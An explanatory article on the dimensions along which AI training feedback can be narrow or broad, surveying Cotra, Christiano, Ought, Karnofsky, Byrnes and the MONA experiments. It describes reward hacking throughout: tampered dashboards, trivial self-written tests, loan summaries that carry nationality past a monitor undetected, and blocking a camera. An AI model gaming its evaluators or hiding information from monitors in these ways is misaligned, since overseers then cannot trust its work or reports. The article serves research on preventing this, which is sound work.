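# Dimensions along which AI training feedback can be narrow or broad

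## What do people mean by narrow and broad training feedback?

Training feedback is the information a machine learning system receives about its performance while it learns. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* defines a training signal as a way to evaluate how well a system is doing in order to help it learn. In supervised learning this signal comes from labels, and in reinforcement learning it comes from rewards. Writers on AI safety often sort feedback into narrow and broad. Roughly, narrow feedback scores how reasonable each of a system's choices looks, and broad feedback scores how things eventually turn out. Proposals for safer training tend to favour narrow feedback, but the two words cover several design choices at once, and it is not obvious which of them would make a system safer.

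### Reinforcement learning, with an email assistant

Suppose a company is training an AI personal assistant that reads and sends email for its user. The assistant's policy is the rule that determines its action in a given situation (the inbox, the calendar, the user's request), and training adjusts this policy. An episode is one whole attempt at a task, such as arranging a dinner for eight colleagues, and it consists of steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines a step as ending at a reward, or at a response from the environment that the policy could take into account. Writing and sending an invitation is therefore one step, however long the invitation is, and the next step begins when a colleague replies.

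A reward is a numerical score for what the assistant did. It comes from an evaluator, which may be the user pressing a thumbs-up button, a second model that imitates the user's judgement, or a program that counts accepted invitations. The reward may arrive after every email or only once, after the dinner.

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of present and future rewards. If the rewards from now on are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the sum is

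r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, a thumbs-up next month counts for as much as one today. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such an objective "fully myopic". The number of steps ahead whose rewards influence how training reinforces an action is the optimisation horizon.

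Suppose the dinner goes well and the user gives a high score after forty emails. Working out which emails contributed to that score is called credit assignment. Ordinary training passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so an early email asking about allergies becomes more likely in future if the episodes that contain it tend to end well. David Lindner, one of the researchers behind *MONA*, explained on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025) that when training cuts this link, future reward no longer gives any incentive for the current action. Human evaluators add a smaller version of the same problem because they react late. In one experiment with a simulated robot, Knox and Stone had the software treat each key press as feedback on what the robot had been doing between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier.

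Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want if the designer understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action receives a high reward by itself. For example, an assistant that earns points for accepted invitations might falsely tell every guest that the chief executive is coming. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are necessary to get it. The assistant might first persuade the user to grade its work from a weekly summary instead of from the inbox, and then write flattering summaries. The first step looks like a helpful suggestion, and the second would achieve little if the user were still reading the inbox.

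These terms describe what training rewards, which may differ from the goals, if any, that the trained system develops. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a system may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning does not directly encourage.

### The contrast of 2018

In early 2018 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a summary of a training scheme devised by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. The summary contains the definitions of narrow and broad reinforcement learning discussed here. That March, habryka (2018) recommended it to readers of the forum LessWrong as a very understandable account of Christiano's views, in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*.

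Christiano had already used the word "narrow" for something slightly different. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two ways an AI system could be said to "learn what I want". In the ambitious sense, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them after the person dies. In the narrow sense, it learns the person's current subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment. This distinction is about which goals a system learns, whereas Cotra's is about training methods more generally. Cotra's narrow category includes the older sense as one method among several, in which a system infers people's near-term aims from their behaviour.

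Narrow training mattered to Christiano because of its role in iterated distillation and amplification. A person first trains an assistant, by narrow methods, to do a job about as the person would do it. In the amplification step, the person delegates pieces of the job to many copies of that assistant, and this team makes better decisions than the person could alone. In the distillation step, training produces a new assistant that quickly reproduces what the team would have decided. Copies of the new assistant then join the person, and the cycle repeats. Each round should yield a more capable assistant, but the last one is trustworthy only if no round of distillation has introduced aims or behaviour that the team did not have, which narrow training is supposed to guarantee.

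Cotra arranges the available methods along a spectrum. At the broad end, people give the learner "a relatively sparse reward signal" that reflects how satisfied they are with the eventual consequences of its actions. Toward the narrow end, they give it a dense signal "based on how reasonable we judge its choices are". Plain imitation of an expert is narrower still.

Cotra's argument for the narrow end starts from the fact that it is hard to write down a broad objective that captures everything people care about. In practice the learner will optimise a proxy, and even a proxy that is almost right may have an optimum that the people who wrote it would consider disastrous. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for the user's satisfaction at the end of the year. Most ways of raising that score are good, such as missing fewer meetings and replying faster, but the highest scores might go to an assistant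 that also filters out every message that could make the user doubt its work. An ordinary learner may never find that policy, but a powerful one searches for the maximum, where a small error in the proxy does the most damage. Cotra claims only that narrow methods reduce this danger, by keeping the learner within the range of known human behaviour, and she concedes that they severely limit its capability.

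### Two definitions that differ in several ways

The definitions differ in three ways. Broad feedback is sparse, based on consequences, and about satisfaction, whereas narrow feedback is dense, based on the choice itself, and about reasonableness. These differences don't have to occur together. A user could score every email a month later, after seeing what came of each, which would be dense feedback based on consequences. The user could also read the day's outbox without the replies and give it a single mark, which would be sparse feedback that isn't based on consequences. Cotra is also tentative about separating narrow feedback from consequences, writing only that "perhaps" people would reward the actions themselves instead of outcomes in the world.

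In both definitions, the learner optimises the expected sum of its future rewards, so narrow reinforcement learning, as Cotra describes it, does not shorten the optimisation horizon.

For example, suppose a user rates each email an assistant writes from 0 to 10 for how reasonable it is. A clear dinner invitation gets an 8 and needs no follow-up. A vague one gets a 5 but draws two puzzled replies, and the assistant answers each with a patient clarification rated 8. The clear invitation leads to a total of 8 and the vague one to a total of 21. Training on the total therefore reinforces vagueness, even though the user rated every email fairly and the feedback is as dense as it could be. Training only on the immediate reward reinforces clarity, because the clear invitation scored 8 and the vague one 5.

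Cotra's example of rewarding actions directly is TAMER, Knox and Stone's method in which a person watches an agent and rewards or punishes it as it acts, while software learns to predict those rewards. TAMER does not fit her definition, because it picks the action it predicts will bring the largest immediate reward (γ = 0), and her wording excludes such a short horizon.

Knox and Stone also tested how well step-by-step human reward works as the horizon grows. One task was mountain car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. They took models of the rewards that 19 people had given in an earlier study and trained agents to maximise the reward each model predicted, at discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. All 19 models produced the worst possible performance on the task at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The agents were learning to collect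 more predicted human reward even as their driving got worse. Knox and Stone watched the agents for five of the models at γ = 1, and each was going round in circuits.

This happens because people tend to give more positive reward than negative. Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 trainers in previous experiments had done so, including several whose agents were performing very badly. With such rewards, some loop of actions will usually bring a net gain each time the agent repeats it, while reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loop that averages half a point per step is worth about 50 points, which may be more than the agent can earn by going to the goal. Knox and Stone call this the problem of positive circuits.

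The mountain-car trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, so their rewards may not have suited a longer horizon. A second experiment removed this mismatch by having each agent learn under the discount factor that the experimenters later assessed. People recruited online taught a simulated robot to cross a small grid to some water. Performance again peaked at low values of γ and fell sharply as γ approached 1, and 86.6% of the trainers created positive circuits. Knox and Stone then changed the task so that reaching the water sent the robot back to the start, with later rewards still counting towards earlier actions. Performance was then generally good at every discount factor below 1, so the failure came from combining a long horizon with mostly positive rewards and a goal that cut the rewards off, rather than from the long horizon alone. These are toy tasks and the failures were harmless, but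 they occurred even though the agents were learning from frequent scores that reflected a person's judgement.

### The exchange under the summary

A reader of Cotra's summary raised much the same worry in a comment, asking whether such a system would try to bring about situations in which some action looks particularly reasonable, like a villain who creates a public threat in order to be seen defeating it. Christiano answered that it potentially would, depending on the time horizon and on how the rewards are calculated. He suggested avoiding the problem by asking a person how good the situation seems before and after the action, and rewarding the difference. The villain then gains nothing, because he loses as much reward by creating the threat as he earns by removing it.

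The reader was not satisfied, since a sum of such differences again rewards the value of the resulting state, which narrow training was meant to avoid. Christiano replied that the aim was something like human-level behaviour under human-level oversight, and that optimising people's sense of value over short time horizons seemed fine for this purpose. He then distinguished narrow from broad training in another way, writing that in narrow training one does not take actions one cannot understand and then evaluate them by their observable consequences.

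Suppose the email assistant sends a supplier a long technical message that its user cannot follow, and the next invoice is 20% lower. Broad training reinforces the message because the invoice fell. But the invoice would also have fallen if the message had contained a false claim or a threat, and a user who sees only the invoice cannot tell these cases apart. Under Christiano's condition, training does not reward the message for the lower invoice, because the user could not judge the message itself.

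His answers point to three safeguards that are not equivalent: a short horizon, a particular way of computing the score, and a rule about what the evaluator may rely on. The reward he proposed depends on how the situation looks after the action, so it does take a near-term consequence into account. The assistant with the vague invitations fully satisfies the last condition, since the user understood every email and scored each on its own merits, but the long horizon still spoiled the result.

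Later work has begun to state these conditions separately. Farquhar and colleagues contrast the ordinary objective, which adds the expected sum of future rewards to the current reward, with one that contains only the current reward. In their method, the evaluator includes in that reward an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, but cannot base the estimate on directly observing what the action led to. The method therefore combines a short horizon with an evaluator who scores before seeing results. If it is safer than ordinary training, either property could be the reason. It is similarly unclear whether the protection offered by narrow feedback in general comes from the short horizon, the frequent scores, keeping results out of the evaluator's sight, or having a person do the judging.

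## Which separate choices does the contrast combine?

Anyone who trains a system by reinforcement learning has to choose the optimisation horizon (how far ahead the system is trained to optimise), the granularity (how large a piece of work gets its own score), and the use of consequences (how the consequences of an action affect that score). The use of consequences involves two separate choices, whether a person or an instrument gives the score, and whether the score is given before or after anyone has seen the results.

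### The optimisation horizon

With a discount factor above zero, even a distant reward keeps a little influence. The alternative is a cut-off, as in the training rule Farquhar and colleagues describe, which weights rewards within the next few steps heavily and leaves rewards past a fixed point out of the sum.

If the cut-off is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can still slightly affect an action. Suppose an email assistant acts on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with a cut-off of two steps. Monday's email is credited only with Monday's and Tuesday's rewards. But Tuesday's email is credited with Wednesday's reward, which shapes how the assistant learns to behave on Tuesday. Wednesday's reward therefore affects Monday's email indirectly, through Tuesday's behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues find this indirect effect hard to predict, though they expect it to be more benign than optimising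 over the whole episode. It disappears when the cut-off is a single step, which makes training myopic.

The training horizon doesn't limit how far ahead the trained system's behaviour reaches. Language models learn to predict one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Developers can also use myopic training to produce far-sighted behaviour deliberately, if the evaluator thinks ahead when scoring. In a post about their method, Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-reward" and contrast it with "foresight-via-optimization", in which the training procedure itself finds which early actions lead to high rewards later. They consider foresight-via-reward much easier to control, because the system is rewarded only for actions that a person predicted would be valuable.

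### Granularity

Granularity is the size of the unit that receives its own score. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defines outcome supervision as feedback on a final result, and process supervision as feedback on each step in a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. A ten-step solution to a maths problem would get one score under outcome supervision and ten under process supervision.

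How fine-grained feedback is can be easily confused with how often it arrives. A manager who scores one email in every hundred individually gives fine-grained feedback, but very little of it. Cotra's word "dense" covers both properties, and some proposals that people call narrow have only one.

A separate score for each step can come from a teacher's line-by-line marks or entirely from information about final results. According to a research summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, many recent systems derive step scores from final results by estimating how well an attempt is likely to end if the system takes a given step and then carries on as usual. If six out of eight attempts that continue from line three reach the right answer, line three might get a score of 0.75.

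### Foresight, hindsight and the evaluator

A foresight score is based on predicted consequences, while a hindsight score comes after someone or something has observed the consequences, in the world or in a simulation. It is natural to picture foresight scores coming from a thoughtful person and hindsight scores coming from a measurement, such as a sales figure.

In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought compared two ways of training an AI adviser on trades, product launches and hiring. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns which decisions look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who evaluates them with the help of AI tools. The two designs differ in both evaluator and timing, but either could change alone. A director could grade each product launch decision a year later,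 using the sales and complaints. Or a forecasting model could score every proposal before anyone acted on it. Ought also suggests an intermediate design that uses a model in roughly this way, to predict long-term metrics and choose between decisions that look about equally good to people in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues would let the evaluator spend thousands of hours researching an action before giving a foresight score, or hear the system's own explanation of why the action is a good idea. Their ban on observed results has borderline cases. For an agent that operates a computer, one of them recommended letting the evaluator see the immediate result of each action, to help avoid simple errors such as approving a click on the wrong link. Such a score depends slightly on the outcome, while a sales figure depends on it entirely, so outcome dependence is a matter of degree.

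### An agent that builds its own dashboard

To see how these choices interact, suppose a company hands its customer support to an AI agent. At step 1, the agent builds a dashboard to report how well the support is going. It can do this honestly, or it can tamper with the dashboard by leaving out failures, such as customers who gave up and left. At step 2, the agent answers a batch of complaints, and the dashboard scores the results.

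An evaluator looks over the design at step 1, before any complaints have come in, and slightly prefers the honest version because it contains more information. The evaluator doesn't realise how much the omission will inflate the later reading. The scores are hypothetical:

| Design of the dashboard | Foresight score at step 1 | Dashboard reading at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Omits failures | 0.5 | 1.0 |

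With a **full horizon**, step 1 earns credit for everything that follows. The honest design is then worth 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 and the tampered one 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so training reinforces tampering. The ranking is the same whether the company gives the two scores separately or gives their sum at the end. Separate scores make credit assignment easier, so the agent may learn to tamper faster. With a discount factor γ, the honest design is worth more only when 0.6 + 0.7γ is greater than 0.5 + γ, which requires γ to be below one third. At γ = 0.9, the tampered design is still worth more, at 1.4 compared with 1.23.

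**One-step horizon with foresight scores.** Now step 1 earns only its own score, and the honest design scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5. Any preference for the honest design is enough, so the evaluator doesn't have to detect the tampering or understand its purpose. With a full horizon, the evaluator would have to prefer the honest design by more than 0.3 to outweigh the agent's gain from the inflated reading.

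This protection disappears if tampering fools the evaluator at step 1. If the evaluator gives the shorter dashboard 0.7 because it looks cleaner, tampering beats the 0.6 for not tampering even with a one-step horizon, which makes it a single-step reward hack.

**One-step horizon with hindsight scores.** Suppose the company distrusts its evaluator's first impression, so it waits and scores step 1 by each dashboard's reading at step 2. Training is still myopic, since step 1 receives only its own score, but that score is now 0.7 for the honest design and 1.0 for the tampered one. Training again favors tampering, because the later result now affects it through the score instead of through the horizon.

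A model that predicted the reading accurately at step 1 would give the same two scores without observing anything. So a foresight score can also favour tampering if the evaluator predicts the number on the dashboard rather than the quality of the support.

**A human auditor.** The company could instead have a person score step 2 rather than use the automatic reading. Suppose the auditor catches tampering with probability p and then scores step 2 as zero, but otherwise gives the same scores as the dashboard. With a full horizon, the tampered design's expected total is 0.5 + (1 − p) = 1.5 − p, which is less than the honest total of 1.3 only when p exceeds 0.2.

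If the company keeps the one-step horizon but scores step 1 by what the auditor later concludes, honesty earns 0.7 and tampering earns 1 − p, so honesty scores higher only if p exceeds 0.3. With a one-step horizon and foresight scores at step 1, the auditor's skill makes no difference to the choice of dashboard, because the score at step 2 doesn't count toward that choice. A human judge helps to the extent that they notice the tampering, so an auditor who never notices it is equivalent to the dashboard.

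**A longer step.** All of this assumes that step 1 ends when the dashboard is finished. The company might instead ask for the dashboard and the answers to the complaints together and give them a single score. A one-step horizon would then cover both, and tampering would win by 1.5 to 1.3, as it did with the full horizon. A short horizon gives no protection against a scheme that is rewarded within one step, so the size of the steps matters as much as their number.

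### Why short horizons and per-step scores look like one idea

With a one-step horizon, someone has to score each step. If the company gives only a total of 1.3 or 1.5 at the end, that total reinforces only what the agent did at step 2, and step 1 gets no signal. The agent would then have no reason to build one dashboard rather than the other.

The dependence doesn't run in the other direction. A company that scores both steps separately can still train the agent on the sum.

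Every myopic training scheme for a task of several steps comes with step-level feedback, so it is easy to credit the feedback with effects of the short horizon. When Farquhar and colleagues presented their method online, a reader asked whether it simply meant using process-based feedback and no outcome-based feedback. One of the researchers replied that the method also stops rewards from passing backwards in time, which he called "a semi-orthogonal axis", since one can use process-based feedback and still let rewards pass backwards. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave the myopic and ordinary systems identical feedback, so only the horizon differed.

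Credit assignment is still necessary with a shorter horizon, but the evaluator has to do it instead of the training procedure, by judging at step 1 what the dashboard will be worth later. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an approach that leaves credit assignment to training. In reward modelling, a user gives feedback on a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the user's judgement, and reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that this model scores highly. The user only has to evaluate outcomes, and the search determines which actions led to them. Leike and colleagues consider this an advantage. Feedback on how good each action is would require the user to know roughly the best way to do the task, and they doubt that such feedback would usually lead to strongly superhuman performance.

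In the dashboard example, though, this same search discovers the value of tampering. A company that lets the optimiser assign credit doesn't have to know which early steps matter, so it may not notice when one matters for a bad reason.

### Where existing methods fall

Researchers developed most of the methods in the table for reasons unrelated to the contrast between narrow and broad feedback. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) to transfer human knowledge to an agent, so that it would need fewer trials to learn a task. In TAMER, as in COACH (MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), a person rewards the agent as it acts. Leike and colleagues classify the feedback in COACH as advantage, meaning how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do in that situation.

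In preference training on single replies, people compare two answers from a chatbot, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A process reward model scores each line of a chain of thought. Training on test results rewards a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests. An approval-directed agent, which Christiano proposed in 2014, takes the action it expects its overseer to rate highest after thinking it over.

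| Method | Optimisation horizon | Unit with its own score | Evaluator | Foresight or hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | One step | Each action | A person, through a learned model | Mostly foresight |
| COACH | One step, in its basic form | Each action | A person | Mostly foresight |
| Preference training on single replies | One step, counting the reply as the step | Each reply | People, through a reward model | Foresight |
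| Process reward model, from human labels | Left open | Each line of reasoning | People, through a reward model | Foresight, if the labeller judges the line itself |
| Process reward model, from final answers | Left open | Each line of reasoning | A check of the final answer | Hindsight |
| Training on test results | Usually the full episode | Usually the whole episode | A test suite | Hindsight |
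| Approval-directed agent | One step | Each action | An overseer, whose rating the agent predicts | Foresight |

Several of these entries are conventions that a designer could change. In TAMER and COACH, the trainer usually sees the start of an action's effect before responding, so the scores aren't pure foresight. Using a human trainer also doesn't require TAMER's short horizon, since people can supply rewards for far-sighted agents too. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* studies this case. The software's designer sets the horizon, and the trainer may not know what it is.

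Preference training on single replies is myopic largely by default. Each episode is a single step, so the developer has no choice to make about the horizon between steps or about granularity. A developer who trains on whole conversations has to make both choices, deciding whether the third reply gets credit for the user's reaction to the fifth and whether people score replies or conversations.

The two kinds of process reward model differ only in where their scores come from, but one kind's scores are based on foresight and the other's on hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues allow human judgements of individual steps as approval, but exclude step scores that a designer has reverse-engineered from outcomes. A process reward model only supplies the scores, so it also leaves the horizon open. A developer could train each line of reasoning on its own score or on the sum of the scores of all later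 lines.

### What "process-based" means in different proposals

Writers on AI safety often call the narrow end of the contrast "process-based". The term has at least three meanings, each of which combines the choices above in a different way.

Ought's definition emphasises understanding. Process-based systems break a task into parts that humans can understand, and people supervise the reasoning steps directly. Outcome-based systems learn end to end from the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare a process-based system to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work before they saw any results because they understood its modules and deployment plan. They also describe a question-answering system with separate parts for writing search queries, extracting relevant passages and summarising them. Each part learns from human demonstrations or feedback on its own task. In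 a version between process-based and outcome-based, the system learns to write whichever queries lead to highly rated final answers.

They give two reasons to avoid using outcomes. An AI system can't game an outcome measure that plays no part in its training, and for some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over several decades, the outcomes arrive too late to train on. Their design combines fine granularity, foresight and human evaluation. It also requires that people understand what each part of the system is for, which is separate from these dimensions. They want to limit the amount of computation that nobody can interpret.

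In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes a developer who asks an AI system for a plan that looks good to humans and rewards it if the plan makes sense to them, regardless of how well the plan works. The system can then raise its reward only by influencing a fairly simple process, in which a person reads a plan and registers approval. If its reward depended on results, it could also gain by manipulating anything in the outside world that affected how those results were measured. Karnofsky lists myopic systems as a separate option, meaning systems that want a good result immediately and don't care about the longer run. This kind of myopia concerns what a system wants, so it differs from training a system with a one-step horizon.

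Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, needed a 7,000-word exchange with Karnofsky to work out what the proposal involved. As he reconstructs it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the central rule is that training signals should never pass back through a period in which the system acts on the real world and the consequences unfold.

In his example, a project aims to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. The system first thinks in a closed environment, where it can't contact anyone or send data to the internet, though it may read a stored copy of the internet. It then proposes an action, such as emailing a supplier. Usually a simple script sends the email, and the system starts thinking again. In a small fraction of cases, an auditor stops the process before anything happens and scores how reasonable the proposal looks, perhaps by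 comparing it with other proposals from the same starting point. Training then adjusts only the thinking the system has done since its previous proposal and treats everything earlier as fixed.

This scheme has a one-step horizon, and individual steps get foresight scores when there is an audit. The closed environment is meant to keep the short horizon effective. If the system could write to suppliers while thinking, it could influence the world and benefit from the effects within a single step, like the agent that delivers its dashboard and its answers together. Byrnes agrees that the scheme would stop training from gradually reinforcing small manipulations that nobody notices, but he expects it to reduce capability a lot and leave the problem of learned goals largely unsolved.

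The two proposals differ on hidden reasoning. Byrnes found that Karnofsky's version doesn't limit how much thinking a system does out of sight, though he had at first assumed it must. A system could brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can follow, then propose an email, and still satisfy Karnofsky's version as long as it stayed in its closed environment during those hours. It would not satisfy Ought's, because nobody supervised the reasoning that produced the email. Byrnes complains that calling such a scheme process-based is "almost a shell game", since the proposal the auditor reads is itself the outcome of a process the auditor can't see.

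Some systems also fit Ought's opening definition but break Byrnes's rule. For example, an AI research assistant might divide its work into steps that people understand, and a person might score each step on its reasoning alone, while the training adds up the scores over a week of emails and replies. Training would then reinforce earlier emails for leading to situations in which later steps scored well. Ought rules this out later in its text by saying that developers should optimise each component for how well it performs its local role, but a reader who remembered only the phrase about supervising reasoning steps could easily miss this.

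OpenAI's process supervision is a third meaning, and it specifies only the granularity of the feedback. This difference somewhat confused Byrnes when Farquhar and colleagues published their method, because the method looked like the idea he had described, yet their paper distinguished it from process supervision. One of them confirmed that the two ideas were the same. The paper was contrasting the method with work that scores each step and then lets standard reinforcement learning pass those scores back to earlier steps. In the dashboard example, that kind of process supervision would score the honest design 0.6 at step 1 and the tampered one 0.5, but training would still reinforce tampering by 1.5 to 1.3.

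## Does a shorter optimisation horizon prevent multi-step reward hacking?

In the dashboard example, a one-step horizon favoured the honest design because the inflated reading at step 2 no longer counted towards the choice at step 1. The scores in that example were invented, but Farquhar and colleagues tested the same idea by training real systems with a method they call MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

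### How MONA changes the objective

Ordinary training maximises the whole sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, while myopic training keeps only r₁. On many tasks r₁ alone would teach an agent almost nothing, because most useful steps earn no reward at the time. An agent that gets a point for booking a restaurant table gets none for opening the restaurant's website. MONA therefore adds a second score to each step, and the agent learns to maximise

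r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward the task gives for this step alone, and A₁ is the approval, an evaluator's score for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. Opening the website now gets some reward because the evaluator can see what it is for. An action that would help ten steps later for a reason the evaluator doesn't see gets no credit for that benefit.

The change to an existing training system is small. The agent acts through whole episodes as usual. The software then splits each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already there, and runs the usual learning algorithm on them. Because each episode is only one step long, the algorithm can't credit an action for rewards that came later.

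The training rule with a cut-off, which the paper calls M-step myopia, lies between the two extremes. The agent learns to maximise its immediate rewards over the next M steps, plus an approval score that stands in for everything after them. With M = 3, the objective is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + approval

M = 1 gives MONA, and an M as long as the episode gives ordinary training. (The paper's printed formula includes one more reward than this, but its experiments count M = 1 as MONA.)

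### What the theorem proves

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which parts of the future an agent has a reason to influence under each objective. They use a causal influence diagram, which shows actions, states of the environment and rewards as points, with an arrow from each point to whatever it directly affects. In the theorem, an agent has an incentive to control something if the agent could earn more reward by setting that thing directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action.

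Under ordinary training, every later reward counts. An action affects the next state, which affects the states after it, and each state affects its own reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the current approval count. The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect any reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval.

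The proof takes a few lines because the diagram already contains the main assumption, that no arrow runs from later states to the approval. An evaluator who waited for results would add such an arrow, and in one of the paper's experiments, approval based on outcomes brought the hacking back. The agent also has an incentive to control the approval itself, because MONA rewards it for making an action look better to the evaluator than it is.

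The theorem concerns only what the objective rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will be indifferent to later rewards.

### Writing the tests and then passing them

The main experiments varied only the horizon. Ordinary training used the score for the second step to reinforce the first step as well, but MONA did not. In the first task, a language model solved short Python problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return, and then wrote the program. This imitates the situation of a developer who can't reliably check answers and depends on the AI system to help define what counts as correct.

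A second language model rated the tests. Each test got 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The quality score was the average across tests. The rater's instructions included nothing about whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was then the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

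After about 500 training updates, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only that the input [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] produced the output [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], and its program returned whatever list it received. Later in training, it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent's program for the same problem sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached the higher observed score, but MONA did better on held-out tests. Farquhar and colleagues also confirmed that both agents had tried easy tests during training, although only ordinary training reinforced them.

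The scoring rules gave the ordinary agent a strong incentive to hack. The quality score could add at most 0.1 to the total, whereas passing every test added 1 and shortening the program by 100 characters added 0.2. If the rater found ten copies of one test odd and gave them 0.6 instead of 1.0, the ordinary agent would lose 0.04 at step 1 but could gain several times as much at step 2. With a one-step horizon, that 0.04 would be the only difference in reward between the copied tests and a set rated 1.0, so training would reinforce the higher-rated set.

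Trivial tests are the shortest to write, and because they are still correct, a rater checking only for correctness would give them full marks. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, therefore asked Lindner why MONA did not produce them too. Lindner replied that if all correct tests scored equally, training would not push the agent towards trivial ones, and the starting model didn't tend to write them. But he thought the main reason was probably that the rater, although told to judge correctness, also slightly favoured more comprehensive tests. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

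Lindner defends the rater as a reasonable stand-in for a person who can't judge tests perfectly but has a rough sense that ten identical ones are strange. Both agents had the same rater, so its preferences can't explain why only one of them hacked the reward. They may well explain why the MONA agent's tests were good. If a rater slightly preferred trivial tests, MONA would reinforce those instead.

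### Loan decisions

The second task also had two steps. An agent read an invented loan application and summarised the relevant factors, then accepted or rejected the application using only that summary. A monitor, another language model, deducted points if the summary mentioned or alluded to the applicant's nationality. The decision earned +1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 if it didn't.

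The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's cash flow matched the label 70% of the time and nationality always matched it. The best possible average without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A higher average would mean that information about nationality had reached the second step.

In five runs of each method, MONA scored about 0.4 and ordinary training scored well above that. The monitor deducted less than 0.002 from either agent on a scale of 0 to 1, so the ordinary agent's summaries were conveying the forbidden attribute without being detected. To check this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the label the same. The ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

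The monitor made surprisingly little difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still passed on nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The MONA agent also can't have learned much about writing summaries from a score that barely varies. Lindner said the team was surprised that MONA worked here without a further score for including the relevant information. He attributed this to the short applications and the lack of a length limit on the summaries, which let the agent easily repeat everything that mattered.

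Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the hack depended on coordination between the two steps. They gave the agent's summaries to a frozen language model, which had not been through the training, and had it make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did not do much worse than the agent, so the first hack the agent learned needed little coordination. Later, the agent got better at using its own summaries, and the frozen model fell behind.

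The paper calls the early version a "single-step" hack because it could work without the model learning anything at the second step. Yet the payoff still arrived at step 2, and MONA doesn't pass that payoff back to the summary. A one-step horizon therefore removes the incentive for both versions. It does so when the reward arrives at a later step than the action that earns it, even if the model has learned to do something unusual at only one step of the plan.

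MONA doesn't stop the agent from using any information in the summary during the second step. If a summary accidentally contained a trace of nationality, using it would immediately increase the agent's reward. Filan asked why this hadn't happened. Lindner guessed that the training wasn't strong enough or that the model wasn't good enough at extracting the information, and thought it might happen with stronger optimisation.

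### Horizons between one step and fifty

A two-step task only allows a horizon of one or two. To study longer horizons, the researchers used Camera Dropbox, a toy world based on a 2015 blog post by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a grid, usually four squares by four, that contains two boxes and a hole. Its task is to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. It can cheat by using a box to block the camera's view, then pushing both boxes into the hole for 2 points.

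Suppose the intended route takes 8 moves and the cheating route takes 20. The total rewards are 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so cheating earns more over a full episode. An agent that optimises only a few moves ahead doesn't count the reward for the second box, so it treats blocking the camera as a waste of moves.

The researchers based approval on a policy that always pushes in one box and stops. They scored each action by how much reward this policy would collect afterwards. Since the policy never takes advantage of a blocked camera, blocking the camera earned no extra approval.

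They then varied the horizon from 1 step to 50, the length of a full episode. At a horizon of 1, the agent learned to push in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent first cheated from starting positions where cheating earned reward in fewer moves, and at long enough horizons it always cheated. Harder hacks appeared only at longer horizons. In a variant with four partly see-through boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the horizon at which it started cheating.

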